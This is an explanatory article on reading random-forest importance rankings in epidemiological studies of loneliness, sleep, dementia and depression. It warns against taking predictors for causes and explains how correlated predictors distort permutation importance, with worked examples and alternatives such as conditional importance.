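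Patel and colleagues conclude that preventive programs against smoking, abdominal obesity and heavy drinking may substantially reduce multimorbidity. They add that promoting adequate sleep "appears to be beneficial" and should be included in public health recommendations. Both statements are answers to question 4. Decades of other research support the advice on smoking, but for sleep the study provides only a difference in predicted risk between people who reported different hours, because the researchers did not test sleep promotion.

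The study excluded people who already had a listed condition, which removed many whose illness was disturbing their sleep. Some participants could still have had undiagnosed illness, though. Just over half of those who developed multimorbidity had cancer, which can be present well before a diagnosis.

The role of age is harder to judge. The participants were between 39 and 73 when they joined, and the risk of chronic disease rises steeply over that range. Patel and colleagues report 18 candidate variables but list only 17 kinds, from income and diet to air pollution and noise, and the list includes neither age nor sleep duration. Sleep appears in the results, so it is probably the missing variable, which would mean age was not a predictor in the forest. Unless the researchers adjusted for age in some other way, part of the score for smoking may reflect age, because smoking was measured in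 pack-years, which add up over a lifetime. Sleep and waist size also change with age, so their scores may be affected too.

### Loneliness and dementia

The US Health and Retirement Study interviews a representative sample of older Americans every two years. *A data-driven prospective study of dementia among older adults* (Weiss, Puterman and colleagues, 2020) used its data to follow 7,908 people, all free of dementia at the start, from 2000 to 2014. It ranked 65 predictors, from the mother's education to genetic scores. The analysis used age as the time axis, so each forest compared people at the same age, and treated death before dementia as a competing event.

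The researchers grew separate forests for white men, white women, black men and black women, and ordered the predictors by their average rank across the four. Black men made up 4.5% of the sample, or about 360 people, but the ranking from their forest counted as much as the one for white women, who made up half. Low education came first overall, followed by loneliness, low wealth, low income and poor self-rated health. Loneliness ranked third among white men, second among white women, fourth among black men and eighth among black women. It also stayed in the overall top five when they tried three other ways of deciding who had dementia.

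Measures of actual social contact ranked much lower than the feeling of loneliness. In the preprint *A data-driven prospective study of incident dementia among older adults* (2020), having no friends nearby ranked 35th, having no relatives nearby 40th, and having no spouse or partner 54th. Anyone who cites this study as evidence that social isolation leads to dementia has replaced loneliness with isolation and treated a predictor as a cause.

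Current smoking ranked 48th of the 65 predictors, body mass index 59th, and a lack of vigorous physical activity last. Weiss and colleagues had chosen the predictors from the literature behind a 2017 Lancet Commission report, which estimated that nearly a third of dementia cases may be preventable, partly through physical activity. The low ranks don't contradict that estimate, because the ranking reflects how much each predictor helps a forest predict dementia when it already has the other 64, not whether the predictor causes dementia. The same is true of the predictors at the top of the list.

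When the researchers tested each predictor alone in a regression model, receiving food stamps had one of the five largest hazard ratios in all four groups, but it ranked 18th overall in the forests. Only about 3% of participants received food stamps.

Weiss and colleagues put all continuous measures on a common scale to correct for the trees' bias toward predictors with many cut points. This probably did not work, because rescaling moves the cut points without reducing their number, so any bias would still have helped wealth and income. Loneliness was a yes-or-no item and ranked second despite any such bias, which makes its rank as a predictor more convincing.

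In their conclusion, Weiss and colleagues advise caution in reading the results causally and offer the lists as a guide for further research, including quasi-experimental studies, which use events such as a change in the law in place of a randomized trial. They thus answer question 2 and leave question 4 to better-suited designs. They are less cautious in the introduction, where they call understanding the relative importance of these factors critical for planning treatment strategies for groups at greater risk.

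Aschwanden, Aichele and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Cognitive Impairment and Dementia*, analyzed 9,979 people from the same survey, using 52 predictors and up to ten years of follow-up. They divided the sample, used a random survival forest on one part to find the strongest predictors, and fitted Cox models to the other part to estimate the hazard ratios of those predictors. This keeps chance patterns in the first part from inflating the estimates in the second. The hazard ratios describe who develops dementia, but they do not establish whether treating emotional distress would prevent any cases.

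They report that smoking, physical inactivity and genetic scores "appeared less important than expected". Broad measures such as emotional distress and self-rated health did better than narrow clinical ones "when evaluated concurrently to predict" impairment and dementia. With that last phrase, the statement belongs under question 2 and is reasonable, but without it a reader could conclude that smoking does less harm to the brain than doctors used to believe.

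Black participants were also among those at highest risk. Race is best read here as a proxy, a predictor that is associated with causes but is not itself a cause. Black and white Americans differ on average in many ways, including schooling, income and medical care, and including race in a forest captures differences that the other variables miss. Race is not a target for treatment, although its score is calculated in the same way as the score for distress.

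Someone acting on the top predictor would also do different things depending on which study they followed. Weiss and colleagues report that rising body mass index was the top predictor of dementia in the analysis by Aschwanden's group, and that none of that group's top five predictors appeared in their own top ten. They suspect that the earlier list included predictors of death because that analysis did not treat death as a competing event, but they did not test this. The two groups also measured weight differently, one by its change over time and the other by its value in a single year.

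### Depression and the term "risk factor"

In 2022 Elizabeth Handing and colleagues compared 56 predictors of depression in 67,603 people aged 45 to 105 from 18 European countries. They used an ordinary random forest, which predicts a category or a number rather than the time until an event. The outcome was a score of at least four on a depression questionnaire, measured in the same survey round as the predictors. Feeling socially isolated and rating one's own health as poor were the two strongest predictors. Together they accounted for about 22% of the variation in depression in both men and women.

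The abstract calls them the strongest "risk factors". In its press release, Colorado State University, where several of the researchers worked, called isolation "the primary risk factor for depression". The website Neuroscience News republished the release and added a summary calling isolation "the biggest risk factor". Neither claimed that isolation causes depression, and as a statement about prediction the finding belongs under question 2. But the release also describes the study as an attempt to understand why people of this age develop depression, which is closer to question 4.

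The term "risk factor" makes it easy to confuse association with cause. Epidemiologists often use it for any characteristic associated with higher risk, whether or not it contributes to that risk, but most other people take it to mean a cause. Isolation may well contribute to depression, and other kinds of evidence could support that. This survey could not show it, because depressed people often withdraw from others and feel cut off, and a single round of interviews cannot establish which came first.

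Self-rated health was associated with depression about as strongly as isolation was. In men, the odds of depression were 1.99 times as high for each standard deviation on the isolation scale and 1.93 times as high for each standard deviation toward poor self-rated health. In women, the figures were 1.93 and 1.98. A strong risk factor is not always a cause. Rating your own health as poor does not itself bring on depression, and persuading people to give a better rating would not help. Self-rated health probably predicts depression well because people sum up their diagnoses, pain, tiredness and mood in one answer. A feeling of isolation may also sum up a good deal.

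Zhang and Gou (2022) drew a more defensible conclusion in *Machine learning assessment of risk factors for depression in later adulthood*, a comment published in the same journal. They suggest adding a question about perceived isolation to depression screening. This suggestion belongs under question 2. Screening for isolation would be useful even if isolation were purely a result of depression, since a symptom can help find a disease. They also ask for studies that follow people over time, partly to find causal patterns.

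They describe the size of the association less accurately. They write that people who report being isolated have about twice the risk, but the figure of 1.99 is an odds ratio comparing people one standard deviation apart on a scale. If a quarter of people with average isolation are depressed, their odds of depression are 1 to 3. Doubling those odds gives 2 to 3, or a risk of 40%, which is 1.6 times 25%.

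The same research group later published a companion study, *Predictors of Anxiety in Middle-Aged and Older European Adults* (2024), covering 65,684 people and 57 predictors. Loneliness ranked first and poor self-rated health second. In the abstract, the researchers call for further work on the direction of the link between loneliness and anxiety, but in the next sentence they say the findings underscore "the imperative of addressing loneliness" to reduce anxiety. That conclusion does not follow if the direction is unknown, and they acknowledge in their discussion that anxiety may come before loneliness.

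In that study's follow-up analysis, the researchers looked for what predicted loneliness. None of the 16 measures of people's social networks did, including network size and frequency of contact. Living with a spouse or partner was the strongest predictor of being less lonely. It is therefore unclear whether more visitors would make a 78-year-old widow who lives alone less lonely, let alone less anxious. The test may have been weak, though. The network questions were missing from that survey round, so the researchers averaged the answers from the rounds before and after it.

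### Swapping the predictor and the outcome

Researchers studying sleep, mood and isolation have made opposite choices about which variable the forest should predict. *Predicting social isolation in maintenance hemodialysis patients using machine learning methods* made isolation the outcome. Its most important predictors included anxiety and sleep, along with heart failure, income, age and place of residence. So loneliness predicts anxiety in the European survey, while anxiety predicts isolation in dialysis patients. Both can be correct as predictions. If both rankings were lists of causes, treating either problem should relieve the other, but a cross-sectional study like the one in dialysis patients cannot show that treating one would relieve the other.

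The paper nonetheless concludes that its findings allow doctors to carry out targeted screening and "personalized intervention". The model may well help with screening, which falls under question 2. Intervention falls under question 4. Doctors cannot change some of the predictors, such as age, and the study did not test whether treating poor sleep would make these patients less isolated.

Sometimes a predictor partly overlaps with the outcome. In *Psychometric validation and predictive efficacy of a comprehensive depression risk model*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 898 students at a Chinese medical university. They counted students as having depressive symptoms if they scored at least 5 on the PHQ-9, a questionnaire with nine items worth up to three points each, including one about sleep. Their random forest separated these students from the rest with an AUC of 0.872, and physical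 complaints, insomnia and a lack of close friends ranked as the most important features.

To avoid circularity, the researchers kept all nine items out of the predictors. But one item covers disturbed sleep and another covers fatigue, and the predictors included a seven-item insomnia scale and a question about fatigue. A student who sleeps badly and feels tired nearly every day scores 6 on those two items alone, and so counts as having depressive symptoms without reporting a low mood. Insomnia was therefore bound to rank high, whatever its role in causing depression. The finding on friends has a different weakness, since only 23 of the 898 students reported having no close friends.

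Liang and colleagues write in their introduction that they make no causal claims and use "prediction" only to mean estimating current symptoms. In the same introduction, they list analyzing the mechanisms of risk factors "to inform targeted interventions" as one of their aims. They also expect the results to help universities design effective programs.

*Development and external validation of an explainable machine learning model*, a study of depressive symptoms in middle-aged and older adults with low hemoglobin, avoids the problem with one sentence. Hours of sleep were among the model's top predictors by Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the predictors so that the shares add up to it. The authors write that readers should take these results mainly as explanations of how the predictors contributed to the model's estimates, "rather than as evidence of new causal mechanisms",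 which places the ranking under question 1.

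## What correlated predictors do to permutation importance

When predictors are correlated, a permutation score is hard to interpret even as an answer to question 1, what the model uses. If isolation and poor sleep carry much of the same information, shuffling either one reduces accuracy only slightly, so both scores are low. This effect is called sharing here. Shuffling also creates combinations of answers that no real patient has, and a forest's predictions for those combinations can be badly wrong. This second effect, extrapolation, raises the scores. How much either effect matters depends first on how strongly the predictors are related.

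### How closely isolation and poor sleep go together

In New Zealand, older people who apply for publicly funded home support have a standard assessment. McLay, Jamieson and colleagues (2021), in *Loneliness and social isolation is associated with sleep problems*, analyzed 140,423 of these assessments, from 95,045 people aged 65 and over. They counted people as isolated if they lived alone, and as lonely if they said or indicated that they felt lonely. Insufficient sleep meant trouble sleeping plus fatigue that stopped the person finishing normal daily activities. The table gives the odds of insufficient sleep relative to people who lived with others and were not lonely, adjusted for age, pain, mood, illness and many other factors.

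| Group | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Lives alone, not lonely | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| Lonely, lives with others | 1.25 | 1.40 |
| Lonely and lives alone | 1.46 | 1.61 |

Living alone had no clear link with insufficient sleep unless the person was also lonely. Before adjustment, people who lived alone without feeling lonely had lower odds of insufficient sleep than the comparison group (odds ratios of 0.83 in women and 0.62 in men), possibly because frail people more often live with someone who looks after them.

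Ekström, Svensson and colleagues (2024), in *The association between loneliness, social isolation, and sleep disturbances in older adults*, followed 2,897 people in southern Sweden for about six years, from an average age of 67 to 73. Those who reported recurring or constant loneliness at the start had 1.92 times the odds of disturbed sleep at the second examination. Severely isolated people, who lived alone and saw relatives or friends no more than once a month, had 1.88 times the odds. Both estimates adjust for how well people slept at the start. The estimate for isolation is imprecise (95% interval 1.01 to 3.49) because only 126 participants were severely isolated.

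It is less clear whether loneliness or poor sleep comes first. *Loneliness and sleep*, a systematic review, found only eight studies of whether loneliness leads to later sleep trouble, and their results varied. A permutation score depends only on the strength of the link, not its direction, and odds ratios make the link look stronger than it is. In New Zealand, 16.3% of lonely women and 11.2% of other women had insufficient sleep at their first assessment. The correlation between loneliness and insufficient sleep, treated as yes-or-no predictors, is therefore only about 0.07.

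Single yes-or-no questions are crude, so a finer measure would probably show a stronger link. *A two-mediator serial mediation chain*, a study of 1,201 Ghanaians aged 50 and over, used multi-item scales for both isolation and sleep and reported a coefficient of 0.242 between them. If that coefficient is standardized, as is usual, it is comparable to a modest correlation. Loneliness and mental distress accounted for 56% of the link. Many forests also include those two as predictors, so the overlap often involves four or more variables.

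### Sharing

Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, worked out how much correlation lowers a permutation score. They took a simple case, a linear model judged by its average squared error. Its prediction is a sum in which each predictor has a coefficient:

prediction = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₚxₚ

Suppose that every predictor has a variance of 1. Shuffling x₁ gives each patient the value x₁′ of some other patient, which moves the prediction by a₁(x₁′ − x₁). The model's original errors are unrelated to this movement, so the average squared error rises by the average of the movement squared. For two patients drawn at random, the squared difference between their values of x₁ averages twice the variance, which is 2. So

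importance of x₁ = 2a₁²

The coefficient in turn depends on the correlations. Suppose that all p predictors have the same correlation c with each other and the same covariance t with the outcome. (Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. If both have a variance of 1, it equals the correlation.) Each predictor is associated with the outcome partly through its own coefficient a and partly because it goes along with the p − 1 others:

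t = a + (p − 1)ca

Solving for a gives t/(1 − c + pc), and therefore

importance = 2[t/(1 − c + pc)]²

Suppose a study has three predictors. Isolation and poor sleep each have a covariance of 0.5 with the outcome. Blood pressure is unrelated to both and has a covariance of 0.3 with the outcome.

| Correlation between isolation and sleep | Isolation | Sleep | Blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
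| 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

When isolation and sleep are correlated, the model keeps much of its accuracy after the isolation answers are shuffled, because it still has the sleep answers. Once the correlation passes 0.67, blood pressure ranks first, although it has the weakest association with the outcome. At a correlation of 0.24, which is closer to what researchers have measured, isolation and sleep lose a third of their importance scores but still rank above blood pressure.

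Permutation importance depends on the number of correlated predictors as well as the strength of their correlation. If the study also asked about loneliness, mental distress and naps, and all five predictors had correlations of 0.24 with each other and a covariance of 0.5 with the outcome, each would score 0.13. Blood pressure would then rank first even though no correlation in the data is strong. At a correlation of 0.8, each would score 0.03. A researcher who adds questions about sleep to a survey may therefore find that every sleep question falls in the ranking.

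When a model uses two correlated predictors, their permutation importance need not fall to zero, however redundant each becomes. In the example with isolation and sleep, the scores approach 0.125 as the correlation approaches 1, even though either predictor could then replace the other completely. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) treats this as a defect of the method because it breaks one of the paper's conditions for a reliable explanation.

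The effect reverses when two predictors both raise the risk but are negatively correlated. Smoking and old age both raise the risk of death, yet the oldest people in a study may smoke the least, because many smokers have already died. Each predictor then partly masks the other's effect in the raw data, so the model needs both. Suppose each has a covariance of 0.3 with the outcome and the correlation between them is −0.5. The formula gives each a score of 0.72, four times the 0.18 it would give if they were uncorrelated.

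Gregorutti and colleagues checked the formula against forests of 1,000 trees. They simulated two predictors with correlations from 0 to 1, then groups of 2 to 62 predictors with correlations of 0.5, and the average scores followed the formula closely in both. In another simulation, two predictors had a correlation of 0.9 with each other and 0.7 with the outcome, four independent predictors had a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome, and six were irrelevant. The forest at first gave the two strongest predictors lower scores than the four weaker ones. The researchers then repeatedly removed the lowest-scoring predictor and regrew the forest. Near the end, one of the correlated pair dropped out, and the other rose to first place.

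The formula is exact only for linear models with squared error. Gregorutti and colleagues could not find an equally simple expression for yes-or-no outcomes, and the C-index of a survival forest is even less like squared error, since it changes only when the ranking of patients by predicted risk changes. A survival forest is unlikely to reproduce the numbers in the example, but correlation lowers importance there too, because the forest can still use the second predictor in place of the shuffled one.

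### Extrapolation

The usual example of an impossible patient is a pregnant man. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, point out that shuffling pregnancy in a data set that also records sex produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. Similarly, if a study records both hours in bed and hours asleep, a shuffle can produce a patient who spends five hours in bed and sleeps nine. It can also produce one who spends ten hours in bed and sleeps four, which is possible but rare, so the forest will have been trained on few such patients, or none.

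In the Swedish study, 62% of participants were married or cohabiting, and 27% were at least mildly isolated, which by definition meant living alone. If someone grew a forest on these data and shuffled the isolation answers, about one in six participants would be recorded as both living with a partner and living alone.

Permutation importance can be positive for a predictor that has no bearing on risk if it is correlated with one that does. Suppose risk depends only on hours in bed, and everyone in the study who spends ten hours in bed sleeps about nine, while everyone who spends five sleeps about four. A tree can separate the two groups equally well by splitting on either variable, so suppose half the trees split on time in bed and half on time asleep. A patient with ten hours in bed and nine asleep goes to the high-risk group in every tree and gets a score of 80. If shuffling hours asleep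 changes the nine to four, the trees that split on time in bed still give 80, but the others give 20, so the forest's average falls to 50. The patient's real risk has not changed, so the forest's error rises and hours asleep receives a positive importance.

This forest does use hours asleep, so the score is, strictly speaking, a correct answer to question 1. But it measures how the forest would handle patients who won't occur in practice. The two questions are interchangeable for real patients.

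Hooker and Mentch produced this effect in a simulation where the outcome depended on one predictor, x₁, but not on a second, x₂, which had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. They grew forests on 200 observations and repeated this 100 times. The forests' predictions depended on x₁ where there were data, but elsewhere they also depended on x₂. The data lay along a diagonal band, while the shuffled points filled the whole square. In the empty corners, the trees based their predictions on observations from one end of the band or the other, and almost any observation could end up in the same terminal node as a shuffled point.

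Their main simulation had ten predictors, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 2,000 observations. The outcome was

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + a little noise

so a correct ranking by coefficient puts x₁₀ first and x₉ second, then x₁ to x₅ tied, and x₆ last. Hooker and Mentch fitted a random forest, a neural network and a linear model, and averaged the ranks over 50 repetitions. When all the predictors were independent, the three models agreed on this order. The researchers then gave x₁ and x₂ a correlation of 0.9 and left the rest alone. The forests and neural networks now ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, which have the same coefficient, and often above x₉, which has a larger one. The linear models kept the correct order.

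Linear models avoided this problem because a straight line continues at the same slope outside the data. Hooker and Mentch prove that the expected permutation score of a predictor in a linear model depends only on its coefficient and its spread, regardless of its correlations. This matches the 2a² above. The linear model's predictions for impossible combinations were also right, because the outcome really was a sum of the predictors.

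A linear model with products of predictors can do much worse. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a regression with pairwise products to a well-known data set of 506 Boston housing records. Shuffling one predictor, the share of land zoned for large lots, raised the squared error by about 220. The variance of the house values is only 84, so guessing the average value for every house would have been far more accurate. When the researchers kept the shuffled values close to realistic ones, the increase fell to 0.72.

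The random forest was much less affected on the same data. This makes sense because a forest predicts by averaging outcomes in its data, so its predictions stay within the range of those outcomes. That limits its errors on impossible patients, while a regression's errors have no such limit. Extrapolation therefore does not always ruin a forest's ranking.

Borgonovo and colleagues also repeated the simulation with ten predictors. Their forests again gave inflated scores to x₁ and x₂, but their neural networks, unlike those in the original study, gave scores close to those for independent predictors.

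### Why the same score can be too low and too high

Gregorutti and colleagues find that correlation lowers permutation scores, while Hooker and Mentch find that it raises them. Their formulas agree, but as the correlation increases, Gregorutti and colleagues hold each predictor's association with the outcome constant, while Hooker and Mentch hold the coefficients constant.

The equation t = a + (p − 1)ca relates t to a. For isolation and sleep, p is 2, so t = a(1 + c). If t stays at 0.5, a must fall as the correlation c rises. If a stays at 0.5, t must rise with c, because each predictor picks up more of the other's effect.

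| What stays fixed | Correlation | Coefficient a | Association t | Score in a linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Association | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Coefficient | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025) treat the case with fixed coefficients more fully in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*. They define permutation importance as the square root of the rise in squared error, and show that for a linear model it equals the coefficient times the square root of twice the predictor's variance. Correlation therefore affects it only through the variance. If the model is instead refitted without the predictor, the resulting score shrinks steadily as the correlation grows, because the remaining predictors absorb the omitted predictor's information.

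In their simulations, the permutation score rose with correlation because they made predictors correlated by mixing a little of each into the others, which also increased the predictors' variance. Standardizing the predictors would remove the rise.

They then ran the same simulations with random forests, using 3 to 12 predictors and 20 to 2,000 observations. The forests' scores followed the theory fairly well when the predictors were correlated but fell clearly below it when they were independent, as one would expect if forests favor correlated predictors. But the simulations could not show a correlated predictor overtaking an independent one, because all the predictors in a run were equally correlated with one another.

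When the true coefficients are held fixed, correlated predictors gain importance in a forest for a second reason besides extrapolation. A tree considers one predictor at a time, so it responds to a predictor's total association with the outcome, including the effects of predictors correlated with it, and not to its coefficient alone. In Hooker and Mentch's simulation, x₁ and x₂ each had a coefficient of 1 and their correlation was 0.9. A split on x₁ therefore separated the observations almost as well as if x₁ had a coefficient of 1.9, while the strongest independent predictor had a coefficient of 1.5. Trees will often split on x₁ or x₂ first, and permuting a predictor used near the top of a tree increases prediction error the most. Bladen and colleagues give this explanation for inflated forest scores, and Hooker and Mentch also say that extrapolation alone does not explain why both x₁ and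 x₂ rose in importance.

By the same reasoning, a forest should underrate two predictors that both raise the risk but are negatively correlated. With a fixed coefficient, the negative correlation makes t smaller than a, so splitting on either predictor gains little. Bladen and colleagues report this pattern from earlier work. In the smoking and age example, by contrast, t was fixed and the coefficients had to grow.

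A medical study has one set of patients with one set of correlations, and whether a permutation importance score seems too low or too high depends on what the reader compares it with. Suppose isolated people in the study die much sooner than others, and a doctor expects isolation to rank near the top. If isolation shares its information with loneliness, distress and poor sleep, its score may seem too low to the doctor. The same score may seem too high to someone who wants to know how much isolation adds once the others are known, which a coefficient in a Cox model is meant to show.

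Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, show that this ambiguity does not go away with more data. They studied the permutation scores in four widely used software packages, including randomForestSRC, for forests that predict a number. As the sample grows, each version of the score converges to a sum of three terms. The first two are related to established measures of how much outcome variation a predictor explains. The third grows with the dependence among the predictors and has no such meaning. The proof assumes that every combination of predictor values can occur, so the third term can appear even when permuting creates no impossible patients. The paper concludes that when predictors depend on one another, the permutation score estimates the wrong quantity for finding influential ones.

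### A test for extrapolation

Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, propose a way to check whether extrapolation makes a particular forest's scores unreliable. Each prediction is based on the study patients in the terminal node that a new patient reaches, and the method compares them with the new patient. If they are similar, the prediction is well supported. If shuffling has produced a patient unlike anyone in the study, the study patients in the node will differ greatly from that patient.

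Before growing the forest, the researchers add a column of random numbers unrelated to any predictor. They then shuffle one real predictor, run the patients through the forest, and calculate each patient's average distance from the others in the same terminal nodes. They do the same after shuffling the random column. Some distance is normal in both cases, but clearly larger distances for the real predictor are a sign of extrapolation.

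To test whether the gap between the two distances could be due to chance, the computer randomly swaps them within each patient many times and counts how often the swapped data produce a gap at least as large as the real one. The p-value is the chance of seeing such a gap if shuffling the real predictor took patients no further from the data than shuffling random numbers did. A low p-value is a warning that the importance score may be unreliable.

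Foote and Krizanc tested the effect of correlation using simulated data with 500 observations. They treated conditional importance, which is calculated by shuffling a predictor only among similar observations, as the correct answer. When two of the eight predictors had a correlation of 0.75, their permutation scores were far above their conditional scores, and their p-values were mostly between 0.0001 and 0.0002. For the six independent predictors, the two scores were similar and the typical p-value was above 0.5.

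In another simulation, six of the eight predictors formed two groups of three, with correlations of 0.75 within each group. Permutation importance ranked the two independent predictors last, and conditional importance ranked them first. The conditional score measures only what a predictor adds to the others, and *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) argues that it can seriously underrate correlated predictors, so neither score is simply the right one. But a low p-value shows that the two scores are likely to disagree.

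The test becomes less able to detect correlated predictors as the number of predictors grows, which matters for medical data. With many predictors, the distances between all patients become nearly equal. Foote and Krizanc ran the test with 50 to 150 observations and 10 to 250 predictors, in groups of ten correlated ones. As they added predictors, the p-values of correlated predictors rose until the test could no longer detect them. A high p-value in a study with a hundred predictors is therefore weak evidence that a predictor is uncorrelated with the others. For such data, they suggest first combining the predictors into a few summary variables.

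Foote and Krizanc applied the test to ordinary forests, but it should also work for survival forests because the distances don't involve the outcome. A high p-value doesn't rule out that a predictor shares its score with others, since the test detects only extrapolation. Five modestly correlated predictors could all pass it and still lose most of their scores to one another.

It also concerns shuffling, whereas randomForestSRC now by default sends patients down the wrong branch at splits on the predictor. That method may well have the same problem, because a patient sent the wrong way at a split on hours asleep then reaches later splits, and finally a terminal node, that the tree built for patients with different hours in bed.

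### Is a low average correlation enough?

A researcher might respond that the average correlation among the predictors is low. This defense has some support when the concern is extrapolation. Foote and Krizanc included a group of three predictors with correlations of 0.25, and their permutation scores were only slightly inflated. Hooker and Mentch found that the inflation from weak correlations disappeared in large samples. The link between loneliness and insufficient sleep in New Zealand is weaker still, and more than four in five lonely participants did not have insufficient sleep. Real people with every combination of the two are easy to find, so shuffling either answer would mostly produce realistic patients.

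However, the average correlation can be low even when some predictors are strongly correlated. A forest with 20 predictors has 190 pairs. If isolation and sleep had a correlation of 0.8 and all the other pairs were unrelated, the average would be 0.004. The average can also be low when a larger group is correlated. The 2019 sleep study by Wallace and colleagues had 47 predictors, 15 of them about sleep. If those 15 had correlations of 0.5 with each other and all the other pairs were unrelated, the average over all 1,081 pairs would be about 0.05. Yet in a linear model, each sleep measure would have only 1/64 of the score it would have if it were unrelated to the other sleep measures.

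Predictors can share importance even when they are only weakly correlated. If the 15 measures had correlations of only 0.1 with each other, each would keep a sixth of its score. So when a questionnaire asks about the same topic many times, sharing can be substantial even if the average correlation is low. Comparing a single sleep question with a single smoking question would then understate the importance of sleep. Scoring the whole group of sleep questions together largely avoids this problem.

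Correlation can also miss nonlinear relationships. In one of Foote and Krizanc's simulations, two predictors were the sine and cosine of the same random angle. Their correlation was zero, but each determined the other except for its sign. Permutation importance overrated both predictors, and the test flagged them. Sleep could behave similarly. If seriously ill people sleep either very little or a great deal, and healthy people sleep about seven hours, then illness and hours of sleep could have a correlation near zero. Shuffling hours of sleep would still give many seriously ill people seven hours of sleep, a combination that is rare in the data.

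Several predictors can also completely determine another, even if each is only weakly correlated with it. If a study records ten diagnoses and their total, each diagnosis may have only a modest correlation with the total, but together they determine it exactly. Shuffling the total would produce patients with five diagnoses and a total of one.

Finally, the smaller the study, the weaker the correlation that can distort the importance ranking. Hooker and Mentch ran a version of their main simulation in which x₁ and x₂ had coefficients of 0.8, while x₃, x₄ and x₅ had coefficients of 1. They varied the correlation between x₁ and x₂ from 0 to 0.9 and the sample size from 100 to 5,000. In small samples, even weak correlations lifted x₁ and x₂ above the three stronger predictors, especially with out-of-bag scores, the kind that survival forests usually report. With a strong correlation, more data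 reduced the error but did not remove it. The average rank of x₁ and x₂ should have been 4, where 10 is the most important, but it was still at least 5 with 5,000 observations.

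## Conditional, drop-and-refit and joint importance

Statisticians have proposed several replacements for permutation importance when predictors are correlated. Their results on the same data can differ tenfold because each method measures something different. The invented study of isolation, poor sleep and blood pressure illustrates this. Isolation and poor sleep had a correlation of 0.8, and in a linear model each had a coefficient of 0.28 and a permutation score of 0.15. Blood pressure had a permutation score of 0.18.

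### Shuffling among similar patients

Conditional importance also shuffles a predictor, but only among patients with similar values for the other predictors. For example, a patient who sleeps badly can receive another bad sleeper's answer about isolation, but not a good sleeper's. Suppose half the people in a large study sleep badly, and 80% of the bad sleepers and 20% of the good sleepers are isolated. An ordinary shuffle changes the isolation answer for half the participants. A shuffle within each sleep group changes it for only 32%, and most of the bad sleepers are still recorded as isolated, as in the real data.

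In the three-predictor study, sleep accounts for 64% (0.8²) of the variation in isolation. Only the other 36% remains among patients who sleep equally badly, so isolation's conditional score is 36% of its permutation score, or 0.056. Sleep's conditional score is also 0.056. Blood pressure's score stays at 0.18 because it is uncorrelated with the other two predictors.

With dozens of predictors, hardly any two patients are alike on all of them, so the software needs a rule for who counts as similar. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, describe the rule that Strobl and others published in 2008. For isolation it works like this:

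1. Test which other predictors are associated with isolation, and keep those that pass a threshold.
2. In each tree, collect every point at which the tree splits on one of those predictors.
3. Extend each of these splits across all the patients, so that together they form a grid.
4. Shuffle isolation among the tree's out-of-bag patients within each cell of the grid.
5. Measure how much the tree's error rises, and average the result over all the trees.

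If a tree splits sleep at five and seven hours and age at 75, the grid has six cells. A 78-year-old who sleeps four hours can swap answers only with other people over 75 who sleep less than five hours.

Debeer and Strobl found four problems with the original software, an R package called party. It was slow. For numerical predictors it detected only straight-line associations, so it would miss an illness associated with both very short and very long sleep. It chose predictors for the grid by their p-values, and because even a trivial correlation has a small p-value in a large enough study, the grid became finer as the study grew. Its scores also varied more between simulated samples than ordinary permutation scores did.

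Their replacement, permimp, chooses the predictors separately for each tree and uses a test that detects associations of any shape. It also skips grid cells in which a swap could not change any prediction. On a data set of 310 protein fragments and 105 variables, it ran more than ten times as fast as party and gave similar scores.

The threshold in step 1 controls which predictors join the grid. With the default in party, a predictor joined if its p-value was below 0.8, so most unrelated predictors joined too. The default in permimp requires a p-value below 0.05. If the threshold is so strict that no predictor joins, the result is ordinary permutation importance. Two papers that both report "conditional importance" may therefore have used very different grids.

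The size of the grid cells is a compromise. Small cells leave each patient few others to swap with, so the shuffle changes little. In large cells, someone who sleeps four hours may still receive the answer of someone who sleeps six and a half, which brings back some of the extrapolation.

Debeer and Strobl use a screening example to show when each kind of score is useful. A clinic can afford only one of two new tests for a disease. If it has no other test, it should choose the one that predicts the disease better on its own. If it already uses an established test, it should choose the one that adds more to that test, even if the other is better on its own. By the same reasoning, a clinic that already asks about sleep should look at isolation's conditional score before adding a question about isolation.

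### A test on kidney transplants

Under American allocation rules, the better donor kidneys go to patients with better prospects, so a forest could rank donor quality highly just because it carries information about the recipient. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* (2023) tests for this by first using a separate model to predict donor quality from the other predictors. The residual, actual minus predicted quality, is the part that the other predictors do not explain. The researchers then grow a new forest with the residual in place of donor quality and compare the two importance scores.

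They applied the test to about 60,000 adults who received a kidney from a deceased donor between January 2015 and February 2020. A survival forest predicted the time to death, graft failure or rejection from 29 predictors, including a donor quality score that combines ten facts about the donor. Donor quality ranked second in importance (0.0087), behind a score for the recipient's expected survival. The residual had substantially lower importance but still ranked second.

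Refitting the second forest on many random subsamples shows how much the residual's score varies by chance. This makes it possible to test whether the original score is higher than the residual's and whether the residual's score is above zero. Both tests gave p < 0.001. The importance of donor quality therefore came partly, but not entirely, from information it shares with the recipient's characteristics.

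In the three-predictor study, replacing isolation with its residual gives isolation an importance of 0.056, the same as its conditional score. Sleep's score rises from 0.15 to 0.50 because all the credit for what the two have in common now goes to sleep. In the kidney study, the scores for the recipient's age, diabetes and expected survival also rose.

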